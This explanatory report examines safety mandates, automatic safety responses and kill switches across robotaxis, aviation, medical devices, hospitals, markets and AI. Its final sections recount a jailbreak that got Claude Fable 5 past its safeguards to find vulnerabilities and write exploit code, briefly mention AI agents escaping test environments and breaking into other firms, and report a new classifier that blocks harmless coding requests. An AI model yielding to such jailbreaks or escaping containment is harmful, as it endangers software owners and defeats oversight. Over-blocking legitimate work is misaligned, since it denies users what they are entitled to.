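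A regulator could instead fix the ratio of remote operators to vehicles. Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, a secondary source, reports that Chinese regulators long required about one operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the requirement. At that ratio, 829 cars would need about 276 operators. The queue would have been much shorter, but most of the operators would have had little to do on a normal day, and none of them could have helped a car whose link was down.

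Another approach is to run fewer cars when the remote staff are overloaded. In a March 2026 letter to the US senator Edward Markey, the robotaxi company Zoox said that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and will make fewer robotaxis available if necessary. This works only if the company acts early, because a car already stuck at a junction still needs help from the staff.

### The Wuhan outage

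On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan. Police confirmed the stoppage, but reports that a failure in Baidu's cloud computing systems caused it are less certain. China later paused permits for driverless vehicles.

If the reports of a cloud failure are right, Wuhan was a purer common-cause failure than San Francisco, where Waymo's cars met traffic lights that were actually out and most of the cars got through. A fleet whose servers fail may stop even when nothing is wrong on the road, and extra remote staff would not help if they relied on the same servers. But a faulty software update could also stop many cars at once, and if that happened in Wuhan, the lost connection might have played no part.

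If a rule made cars stop whenever they lost contact, the stopping would be graded *required*. If the rule mandated only a connection, and Baidu chose to make its cars stop without one, the grade would be *compliance design*. Until the cause is settled, Wuhan is good evidence that a whole fleet can stop at once, but poor evidence that a connectivity mandate made it do so. A pause on permits limits how many more cars could be caught in the next outage, but it does not change what the existing cars do when they lose contact.

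### When the signal is false

A connection can also do harm by delivering wrong information. Regulators require airliners to carry a terrain awareness and warning system because crews had flown working aircraft into mountains or the ground without realising how close they were. The system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of terrain and obstacles. If it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit something, it sounds a warning to pull up.

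The aircraft's position usually comes from satellite navigation. *Spoofing* means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong place, altitude or time. The warning system may then check the wrong position against its map and order a climb while the aircraft is cruising far above any mountain. These false activations can continue after the aircraft has left the area if the receiver does not recover properly. A sudden climb could injure people in the cabin or bring the aircraft closer to traffic above. Repeated false warnings may also make crews hesitate.

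Regulations require the warning system, but its heavy reliance on satellite positions is closer to a choice designers made about how to comply. Airliners also carry inertial sensors and can use radio beacons on the ground, and either can help expose a false position.

Crews can usually switch off the part of the system that checks the map for terrain ahead. The older warnings continue to work without satellites, because they rely on a radio altimeter, which measures the height above the ground directly below. The crew loses some protection, since the altimeter cannot detect a cliff ahead. Spoofing is a reason to cross-check the position and keep the older warnings, but it is a weak reason to drop the mandate, because flying into terrain usually kills everyone on board.

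### Closing a connection

In October 2018 the medical device company Medtronic disabled internet software updates for its programmers, the machines clinics use to check and adjust pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. About 34,000 programmers had been able to download updates through a virtual private network, an encrypted route to the company's servers, but they did not check that it was still in place before downloading. The security researchers Billy Rios and Jonathan Butts had warned that an attacker could exploit such weaknesses. An attacker who installed altered software on a programmer might have been able to change how a patient's implant worked.

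The US Food and Drug Administration approved a change that blocked Medtronic's programmers, the devices used to adjust implants, from the update network. The company's representatives would install updates from a USB device instead. No one had reported that the flaw had harmed a patient. The programmers could still adjust implants, because that task had never needed the internet.

Downloading updates over the internet was *voluntary* because no rule required Medtronic to deliver them that way. The case is therefore evidence about connectivity, not about a mandate. It also shows that disconnecting tends to delay updates, including security fixes, because they must be delivered by hand. Since 2023, American law has required makers of new internet-capable medical devices to make security patches available, but it lets them choose the delivery method. If a maker chose an insecure network to meet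 this duty today, the grade would change to *compliance design*.

### Keeping a safe function on board

Medtronic could cut the connection because the essential task ran locally. A moving vehicle is a harder case because it still has to reach a suitable place to stop after it loses contact. The lorry developer Aurora requires its vehicles to remain safe if remote staff fail to respond for any reason, according to *Aurora’s Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A lorry in that position would, for example, pull off the motorway. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxis can also pull over without a connection. Waymo wrote to him that its cars can keep driving after losing contact until they find an appropriate place to stop.

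Waymo's letter and its account of the blackout together suggest that a car that lost its link could find somewhere to park, but a car with a working link and an unanswered question waited at the junction. Engineers could fix this by setting a time limit after which the car treats silence as a lost connection. It would then cross cautiously if it could, or move out of the way. Moving without advice can also be dangerous. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over, so the car would first need to check what was around and beneath it.

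California's rules do not clearly require such a limit. They define a *minimal risk condition* as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car standing in the middle of a junction can be stable and stopped. Companies must describe how a car will move away from traffic lanes "to the extent practicable" after a dangerous system failure, but a car waiting for a reply has not necessarily failed. Smith has argued for years that the industry's definition needs a minimum standard. In his view, a car arguably belongs in a lower category of automation if it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

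The new reporting rules should at least make group failures easier to see. Companies testing driverless cars must report each month on vehicles that became immobilised, including whether one blocked an emergency vehicle or stopped on railway tracks. They must also report when several of their cars are stuck in a travel lane within 50 metres of one another.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that Koopman wants regulators to go further and demand proof that a fleet could cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could knock out traffic lights and mobile networks together when ambulances need the roads. The emergency telephone line and the geofencing instructions might then fail along with the link to remote staff. In December, Waymo could still tell its cars to pull over and call them back to the depot. A convincing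 test would block those commands and measure how many cars got out of the traffic lanes by themselves.

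## When has an automatic safety response caused the harm?

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. The pullover was an automatic safety response, a set action that a system takes without waiting for a person when it detects a certain condition. Such responses are safe only in the situations their designers assumed. Aircraft, hospital computers and stock exchanges also use them, usually because people would react too slowly or not at all.

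### The Cruise crash

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. At 9:29 p.m., the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a green light while a pedestrian was crossing the road ahead of them against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

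| Seconds before or after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
| --- | --- |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends its first commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software records a side collision |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
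| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect while the car is still moving |
| 5.8 | The software detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, with the pedestrian beneath it |

Exponent thought the Cruise car might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision with her. Koopman disagrees. Citing Exponent's report, he writes that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have avoided any contact. The pullover had a separate cause, regardless of who is right about the first impact.

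Exponent explained that cause in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with California's Public Utilities Commission. After a collision, the software chose a response by estimating the collision's severity, partly from where the object had struck the car. A frontal collision would have led to an emergency stop. The software rated a side collision as less severe, so it made the car stop in the outermost lane. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect little of the pedestrian except a raised leg, and the tracking data wrongly placed her beside the car.

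That error should not have been enough to move the car, because it was already in the outermost lane. But the car's map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software treated the position as unacceptable. A camera on the left side showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not track them. The software also treated any object that was not a vehicle as a person, so under its own rules the car might have hit someone, but the car still moved off. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the incident.

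Smith, the law professor who wrote about the Waymo blackout, urged some caution about these reports, pointing out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the law firm's clients were Cruise and General Motors and that much of Exponent's analysis is blacked out. The findings about the pullover are probably still reliable, since they count against Cruise.

Koopman thinks the car should have waited briefly for remote staff before moving. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car had already begun dragging the pedestrian. He suggests that Cruise may have made its cars quick to move because the public had criticized robotaxis for blocking traffic. If so, Cruise made this injury more likely by trying to prevent the kind of obstruction that Waymo's cars caused in the blackout.

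### What California required of Cruise

Cruise defended the pullover by saying that its cars were designed to reach a minimal risk condition after a collision, and that this was "required under California regulations" (quoted in Route Fifty's *California suspends Cruise robotaxis, and questions mount*, 2023).

The regulations give that claim little support. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), which also covered commercial services, defined a minimal risk condition as a low-risk condition that a vehicle enters when its driving system fails or a human driver does not take over when asked. The regulations already required a description of how a car would move out of the traffic lanes after a dangerous failure of the technology, but neither that requirement nor the definition mentioned collisions.

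Cruise could have made a better argument from the engineering standard that the regulations relied on. The standard requires a highly automated car to reach a minimal risk condition by itself when a trip should not continue, and a crash is a good reason to end a trip. But the car had already stopped, and Cruise's statement listed "coming to an immediate stop" as one way to reach that condition.

California's traffic law also distinguishes between the two responses. A driver must stop immediately at the scene of a crash that injures someone else, but after a crash that only damages property, the driver must stop at the nearest place that will not impede traffic. Cruise had to certify that its cars were designed to obey traffic law, so it had good reason to program both responses. But Cruise was not required to let a car drive off before establishing which kind of crash had happened. The attribution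 grade for the pullover is therefore *compliance design* at most.

On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits. In its order, the agency found that the pullover "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury" and accused Cruise of failing to disclose it at a meeting the day after the crash. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and wrote an update that would have kept the car still.

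Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles. If the estimate is right, that much driving had only a 5 to 40% chance of producing at least one such collision, so a good record on the road could not have shown that the automatic pullover was safe.

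California's 2026 rules allow the state to revoke a permit if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk of "exacerbating injury", according to Inside Global Tech. The wording fits the Cruise crash and leaves the choice of manoeuvre to the company. That seems wise, because a fixed rule to pull over or to stay put would sometimes be wrong.

### Boeing's MCAS

The Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, came more clearly from a safety rule. It contributed to the crashes of Lion Air Flight 610 in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed 346 people in total.

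A wing stalls, abruptly losing lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, known as the angle of attack. American certification rules require that a pilot has to keep pulling on the controls as an airliner approaches a stall, and that the nose does not pitch up abnormally. Otherwise a pilot could slip into a stall without much effort or warning. The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and further forward. At high angles of attack, the engine housings produced extra lift, which made the controls feel too light. To correct this, Boeing added MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

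Boeing first designed MCAS for sharp manoeuvres at high speed. It would act only if the angle of attack was high and a separate measurement showed that the aircraft was turning or pulling up hard, and it could move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. The company dropped the second condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. One faulty sensor could now set off the following cycle:

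1. The sensor gives a false high reading while a pilot is flying by hand with the flaps retracted.
2. MCAS moves the stabiliser to push the nose down for up to about ten seconds.
3. The pilot corrects this with electric switches on the control column.
4. Five seconds after the pilot releases the switches, MCAS acts again if the reading is still high.

If the pilot reverses slightly less nose-down trim than MCAS adds, the nose becomes harder to hold up with each cycle. On the Lion Air flight, a replacement sensor read 21 degrees too high, and the crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before they lost control. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew cut the electric power to the stabiliser, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but could not move it by hand at the speed they were flying. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

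Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, the lack of information about MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and poor work by the company that had repaired the sensor. They also criticised Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise an unwanted activation and start correcting it within about four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in an early simulator session and judged the result catastrophic. American accident investigators found that Boeing had not examined how crews would cope with the other alarms that a bad sensor sets off at the same time.

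In 2020, a US House committee also blamed Boeing for a lack of openness and the FAA for grossly insufficient oversight. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training, and it persuaded the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the manual. In a 2021 agreement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about how MCAS worked. Boeing had also discovered in 2017 that an alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on most of the aircraft, but it did not tell airlines until after the first crash.

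MCAS, including its single sensor and repeated activations, was *compliance design*, since only the handling standard was *required*. Boeing had room to meet that standard differently, as the revised MCAS shows. It meets the same standard while comparing both sensors, activating only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and leaving a pilot who pulls back on the column able to overcome it. No safety rule called for Boeing's concealment, and some of the rules existed to prevent it.

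The crashes are much stronger evidence against the way Boeing met the standard than against the standard itself. A pilot who stalls an airliner may not be able to recover, and regulators kept the standard when they allowed the MAX to return to service. There is still a case against the standard, because Europe's aviation regulator found in flight tests that the MAX was stable even with MCAS switched off. Boeing had therefore added a powerful system to an aircraft that could fly without it.

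### A drug order the computer would not accept

Crash investigators have to infer what would have happened without the safeguard, but a hospital study could measure it directly. From August 2006 to February 2007, a team led by Brian Strom at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial of a computer block on combining warfarin with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic can strengthen its effect and cause serious bleeding.

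Strom's team divided 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia into two groups. For the first group, the computer blocked orders for one of the drugs if the patient was taking the other. Clinicians could get past the block only by taking extra steps, usually calling the pharmacy. The second group continued their usual practice. The team counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

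| Group | Alerts | Desired responses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Near-absolute block | 194 | 111 | 57.2% |
| Usual practice | 148 | 20 | 13.5% |

The block also delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two of whom were waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The university's review board stopped the trial after about six months. Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quoted Strom as saying the block "actually hurt people".

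At the usual rate, the first group would have given about 26 desired responses instead of 111. The block produced roughly 85 more, or 21 for every patient whose treatment it delayed. If more than one in 21 of the avoided combinations would have caused harm as serious as a delay, the block did more good than harm. The figures don't show whether this was the case, because they measure orders rather than bleeding. Even a clinician giving up on a drug that the patient urgently needed would count as a success.

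The computer detected the combination correctly, but its designers had assumed that any patient could safely wait while a clinician sought an exception. The grade is *voluntary* because the hospital system imposed the block without any law requiring it. This also made the block easy to remove. If a statute had required it in every hospital, four delays at two medical centres would probably not have ended it within six months.

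### China's four-day circuit breaker

On 4 January 2016, the first trading day of the year, China introduced a *circuit breaker* for its stock market, a rule that halts trading when prices move too far. It worked in two stages:

- If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved 5% from the previous day's close, all trading stopped for 15 minutes.
- If the index moved 7%, trading stopped for the rest of the day.

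China's circuit breaker was meant to make a crash less likely by interrupting panic. On its first day, prices fell from the opening bell and set off the first halt at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and within minutes the fall had reached 7%. On 7 January, the market closed for the day 29 minutes after opening, including the time spent in the first halt, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*. Regulators suspended the rule that day, after the market had lost more than 10% of its value in four trading days.

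The thresholds were low for such a volatile market. Another major index, the Shanghai Composite, had fallen 7.4% in one day the previous June, according to a caption in Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). The thresholds were also so close together that, after a 5% fall, a further drop of only 2.1% from the new level would close the market. The first two thresholds of the American market-wide breaker are 7% and 13%, so the equivalent drop is about 6.5%.

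Critics said the rule caused the selling it was meant to calm. An investor who expects trading to stop has a reason to sell first, even if they don't think the shares are overpriced, because they may not be able to sell later. If enough investors do this, they trigger the halt. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found support for the magnet effect in a mathematical model of a market with and without a breaker. As prices neared the threshold, trading surged and prices became much more volatile, which made a halt more likely. The team's analysis of market data supported these predictions. But *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?*, a study of the Chinese episode, found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds.

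These findings could both be true, because traders could rush to sell before the first halt but not after it. China's experience is also a poor test because the breaker closed the market on only two days. Bad economic news was already pushing prices down, and sell orders could have piled up during each 15-minute pause, so it is uncertain how much of the selling the breaker caused. The closures are graded *required* because the breaker certainly stopped trading for most of 7 January and the rule set the thresholds.

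Chen and colleagues also found that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall. It can help when irrational speculation drives trading, but it can do harm when people have good reasons to trade, such as reducing a risk they can no longer bear. A fixed threshold triggers the breaker regardless of why people are trading.

### The American trading halts of 24 August 2015

The United States also halts trading in individual securities. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, approved a mechanism called "limit up-limit down" on 31 May 2012, two years after a "flash crash" in which many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* says the mechanism is meant to prevent trades during large, sudden price moves. Exchanges calculate a reference price for each security, normally from the last five minutes of trading, and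 prevent trades at prices too far above or below it. If the price stays at the edge of the permitted band for 15 seconds, trading in that security pauses for at least five minutes.

American shares fell sharply at the opening on 24 August 2015 because of fears about China's economy. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reported 1,278 halts in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that hold a basket of investments and trade like a share. The 1,278 figure probably includes halts in ordinary shares too. An estimate in Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* put halts in such funds at more than 1,000, or about 85% of the day's total.

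Traders normally keep a fund's price in line with the value of the shares it owns by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. If a halt stops trading in either the fund or the shares, they can no longer do this safely, and the fund's price may drift away from that value. That morning, some funds traded far below the value of their holdings.

However, Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, attributed the halts to a surge in trading volume and a shortage of traders willing to take the other side. The halts therefore did not start the trouble, and many funds would probably have had problems that morning under any rules.

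But the mechanism itself had a flaw in how it set the first reference price. If a security did not trade in the opening auction, the exchange used the midpoint between the opening bid and the opening offer. Suppose a fund is worth $100, but at a chaotic opening the best bid is $60 and the best offer is $100. The reference price is then $80. If trades must stay within 10% of that price, nobody may trade above $88, so the fund's recovery towards its true value sets off a halt. The exchanges' analysis, summarised by the SEC, found that this method often gave a skewed reference price and that most halts occurred in securities with no trade in the opening auction.

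The SEC approved a correction that took effect on 18 July 2016. Exchanges now generally start from the previous day's closing price when there is no opening trade. That price can be out of date after bad news overnight, but a few stray orders cannot distort it. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reported that differences in when and how exchanges responded had made the day worse, and that the exchanges were working to align their procedures. The faulty reference price gets the grade *required* because the plan that bound the exchanges specified how to calculate it. American regulators could repair the mechanism instead of abandoning it because they had traced many of the halts to a particular step.

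### Where the assumptions failed

| Automatic response | What its designers assumed | Where it did harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise's pullover | The software knows where the person is | A pedestrian under the car |
| MCAS | The sensor is right, or pilots will quickly correct the error | A false reading amid several alarms |
| Drug block | The patient can wait for an exception | Patients who needed the drug at once |
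| China's circuit breaker | A pause will calm investors | Investors who feared a longer closure |
| American trading halts | The reference price is close to the true value | Securities with no opening trade |

Better measurement would have helped in three of these cases. The Cruise car had a camera view of the pedestrian's legs, the MAX had a second sensor, and the exchanges had the previous day's prices, but none of them used that information to check the measurement that triggered its response. Better measurement would not have helped the hospital patients, who needed a faster way to get an exception. In China the index was presumably accurate, and the problem was how investors might react to the rule itself.

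Adding a check takes time, and some systems have less of it than others. A car that has just hit someone can usually stand still for a few seconds while a person looks at the video, but an aircraft close to a stall may need correcting at once. Waiting is also an automatic response, and it can depend on someone being available to help. Waymo's cars waited at dark junctions for staff who were too busy to answer. Koopman proposes that a car must not move after a crash until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it. A rule could adopt that condition without prescribing a manoeuvre, but it would also need to cover a car that cannot meet the condition and is blocking an ambulance.

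## What else stops when a kill switch is used?

Unlike circuit breakers and automatic pullovers, which act by themselves, a kill switch leaves the decision to a person or an authority, who can consider circumstances that no fixed threshold covers. Trading firms have had kill switches for years, and regulators have good reason to insist on them. But whoever uses one may not know what else depends on the system it stops.

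### Stopping a trading firm

Since 2011 the SEC has required brokers with direct access to American markets to block orders that would exceed preset financial limits or that look like mistakes. Since January 2018, European Union law has more explicitly required any firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately, on every market it is connected to. Unlike market-wide halts, these controls stop only a single firm.

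Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, showed why a firm might need stopping. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC's 2013 order against the firm describes what went wrong:

1. A technician copied new software to seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers and missed the eighth.
2. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on an obsolete function, which was still present on the eighth server.
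3. When the market opened, that server kept sending orders because the old function did not register that they had already been filled.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers, which then began to do the same thing.

Knight made about four million trades from 212 customer orders. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing stopped the orders when the account exceeded it. The losses averaged about $10 million a minute, so if they had built up evenly, cutting the firm off after five minutes would have saved about $400 million. The American rule was already in force, and the SEC fined Knight $12 million for breaking it. The case strongly supports such controls, but it also shows that a firm can be subject to a mandate and still lack the safeguard.

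Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades. Suppose a firm has bought $50 million of shares and is protecting itself by selling $50 million of futures, a position that gains value if the shares fall. If someone presses the kill switch when the firm has sold only $20 million of futures, the other $30 million of shares is unprotected, and a 2% fall in prices would cost the firm $600,000. If the switch also blocks new orders, the firm cannot reduce that exposure. Knight had a similar problem on a much larger scale. It still held billions of dollars of shares after the faulty orders stopped, and it reportedly sold them to Goldman Sachs at a discount.

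A better switch would let through orders that reduce the firm's exposure. The European rule allows this, because it requires firms to be able to cancel unfilled orders but does not require them to stop trading afterwards. It also requires firms to track which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order, so that they can cancel only the orders causing trouble. The ability to cancel is therefore *required*, but blocking a firm's own hedges is *compliance design*, a choice about how to meet the rule.

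### An off switch in every home

An attacker could also take control of a kill switch. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, security researchers at the University of Cambridge, made this argument about electricity meters in *Who controls the off switch?* (2010). Energy companies were starting to install hundreds of millions of smart meters that could cut off a home's supply remotely. The companies mainly wanted the switch so they could move customers who had not paid onto prepayment without sending someone to the house. It could also help them ration power during a shortage.

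Before smart meters, an attacker had to target power stations or the grid to black out a country, and these were increasingly well defended. With smart meters, the attacker could instead steal the cryptographic keys that authenticate disconnection commands, or hide malicious code in a software update, and cut off power to millions of homes at once. Anderson and Fuloria suggested defences including shared control of the command, backup keys, limits on how fast homes could be disconnected, and a way to override the switch locally.

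Britain kept the switch but adopted measures close to two of these ideas. Ian Levy of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, described the design in 2016. A disconnection command needs a digital signature from the energy supplier and a second cryptographic code from the central company that carries messages to the meters. Each meter checks both, so an attacker who steals one organisation's keys can't disconnect anyone. The system also holds back commands for investigation if a supplier sends more than an agreed number. If a supplier normally cuts off 50 homes a day and its threshold is 100, an attacker with both sets of keys could cut off only about 100 homes before the system held the rest.

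The government made suppliers install meters with this switch, but the switch's purposes were mostly commercial, so this was hardly a safety mandate. No attacker is known to have used it to black out a country. The argument still applies to any official kill switch that works across a whole industry, and the British design suggests that it is worth limiting how much such a switch can stop at once, even when the keys are well guarded.

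### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to its Project Glasswing partners, a small group of trusted organisations, for defending software.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. in Washington, Anthropic received an export control order from the US Commerce Department. The order barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that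 the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

Access returned in stages. The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. The next day, Fable 5 came back worldwide on Anthropic's own services. Access through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds was to follow as quickly as possible. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, wrote that the suspension lasted 19 days.

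The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relates former White House AI czar David Sacks's version of the official case. By his account, the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable, the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused, so the administration reluctantly imposed the export control as a last resort.

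Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. It had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had mentioned the vulnerabilities but not the exploit code. The company later tested eight other models, including a small one of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that if every company had to withdraw models over findings like this, new releases would essentially stop. It supported letting the government block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in statute.

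The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) found it awkward that Anthropic had described its models as exceptionally dangerous and then called the jailbreak trivial. Both can be true if the safeguards still held back the dangerous abilities. Anthropic says it deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so a jailbreak can get some blocked requests through without reaching anything dangerous. Anthropic's test results are more specific than Sacks's description and, if they are right, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. But Anthropic had an interest in those results because it wanted its product back. The government's motives are also open to question, because the Pentagon was already in a legal fight with Anthropic and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' comparable models.

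The order *required* the company to cut off foreign nationals. The company also cut off Americans, which was a matter of *compliance design*, although it had no other reliable way to comply on the evening of 12 June. A system for checking nationality would have let it cut off only foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to evaluate whether they need such controls. These checks would narrow the effect of a similar order, but an AI company would then hold identity records on an enormous number of people, and someone could steal them.

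### Who lost access

The documented effects on customers are mostly losses of access. Anthropic said it was recalling a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Security teams at the Glasswing partners lost a tool for finding software flaws before attackers did. The American teams were without it for at least two weeks, and many of the foreign teams for longer. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) reported that researchers signed open letters demanding the models' return, and that members of Congress from both parties asked for the order's legal justification. None of this shows that any attack succeeded or any repair came too late because the models were off.

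The timing probably limited the damage. Fable 5 had been public for three days, so few customers could have built anything important on it. The same order against a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would have been far more disruptive.

Some of the disruption also outlasted the suspension. Anthropic trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to catch the technique in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also produces more false activations than before, flagging harmless coding and debugging requests from programmers who use the model for ordinary work.

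Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, noticed that export controls might also shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Such controls apply most naturally to a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so a control on them would barely affect the public, but it would restrict employees who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents. The June order explicitly covered such employees. Anthropic still had a new classifier ready in under three weeks, so the order did not prevent the repair, but it may have slowed it.

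Mishcon de Reya noted that the US government had withdrawn a commercial product from all customers outside the United States with a few hours' notice, and that a domestic dispute had been enough to cause this.

### The British proposal

While Anthropic's models were offline, British MPs were debating a kill switch of their own. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had proposed adding one to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, working with the campaign group ControlAI. His clause, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let a minister receive powers to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems they deploy. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe three things:

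- Someone or something has compromised an important network or information system, or its operation has broken down.
- An AI system caused the problem or contributed to it.
- The problem poses a catastrophic risk, such as severe, large-scale harm to human life or large-scale disruption to essential services.

Data centres would have to install whatever equipment a shutdown needs, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order.

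Sobel's clause was not in the bill that reached the House of Lords, where the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones and two others proposed a revised version. Their text, in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would also put duties on companies that deploy AI systems on a substantial scale. Someone who fails to meet the requirements could go to prison for up to two years.

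Supporters argue that a government should be able to stop an attack launched from its own territory. Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, gave the example of someone using British data centres for cyberattacks, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. Clement-Jones called the powers a "vital safety net". ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* discussed his proposal alongside recent admissions by AI companies that their agents had escaped test environments and broken into other firms. Members of the US Congress have proposed an AI Kill Switch Act for similar reasons.

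The government rejected the idea in September. In a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), a spokesperson said that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect Britain from superintelligent systems built in America. This is a good objection to relying on the switch as a general defence against AI, but it is weaker in Miotti's example, where the computers doing the damage are in Britain and turning them off would at least stop that attack.

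The objection that a kill switch would also stop unrelated services has received less attention. A large data centre usually houses equipment for many customers, and shutting it down cuts them all off. In September 2025 a battery fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, damaged 96 systems. Officials had little choice but to switch off another 551 to protect them, more than five times as many as the fire had damaged. People across the country lost access to government websites and post office banking.

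Baroness Kidron, who put her name to the Lords shutdown clause, also proposed extending the bill's protections to smaller data centres if an incident there could significantly affect the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). But neither version of the shutdown clause requires the minister to find out what else a data centre runs, or its operator to keep other customers' systems going. A hasty shutdown order could itself cause the large-scale disruption to essential services that the clause treats as a catastrophe. The detailed regulations could fix this, for example by requiring operators to keep an up-to-date list of critical customers and to wire buildings so that they can isolate the AI equipment.

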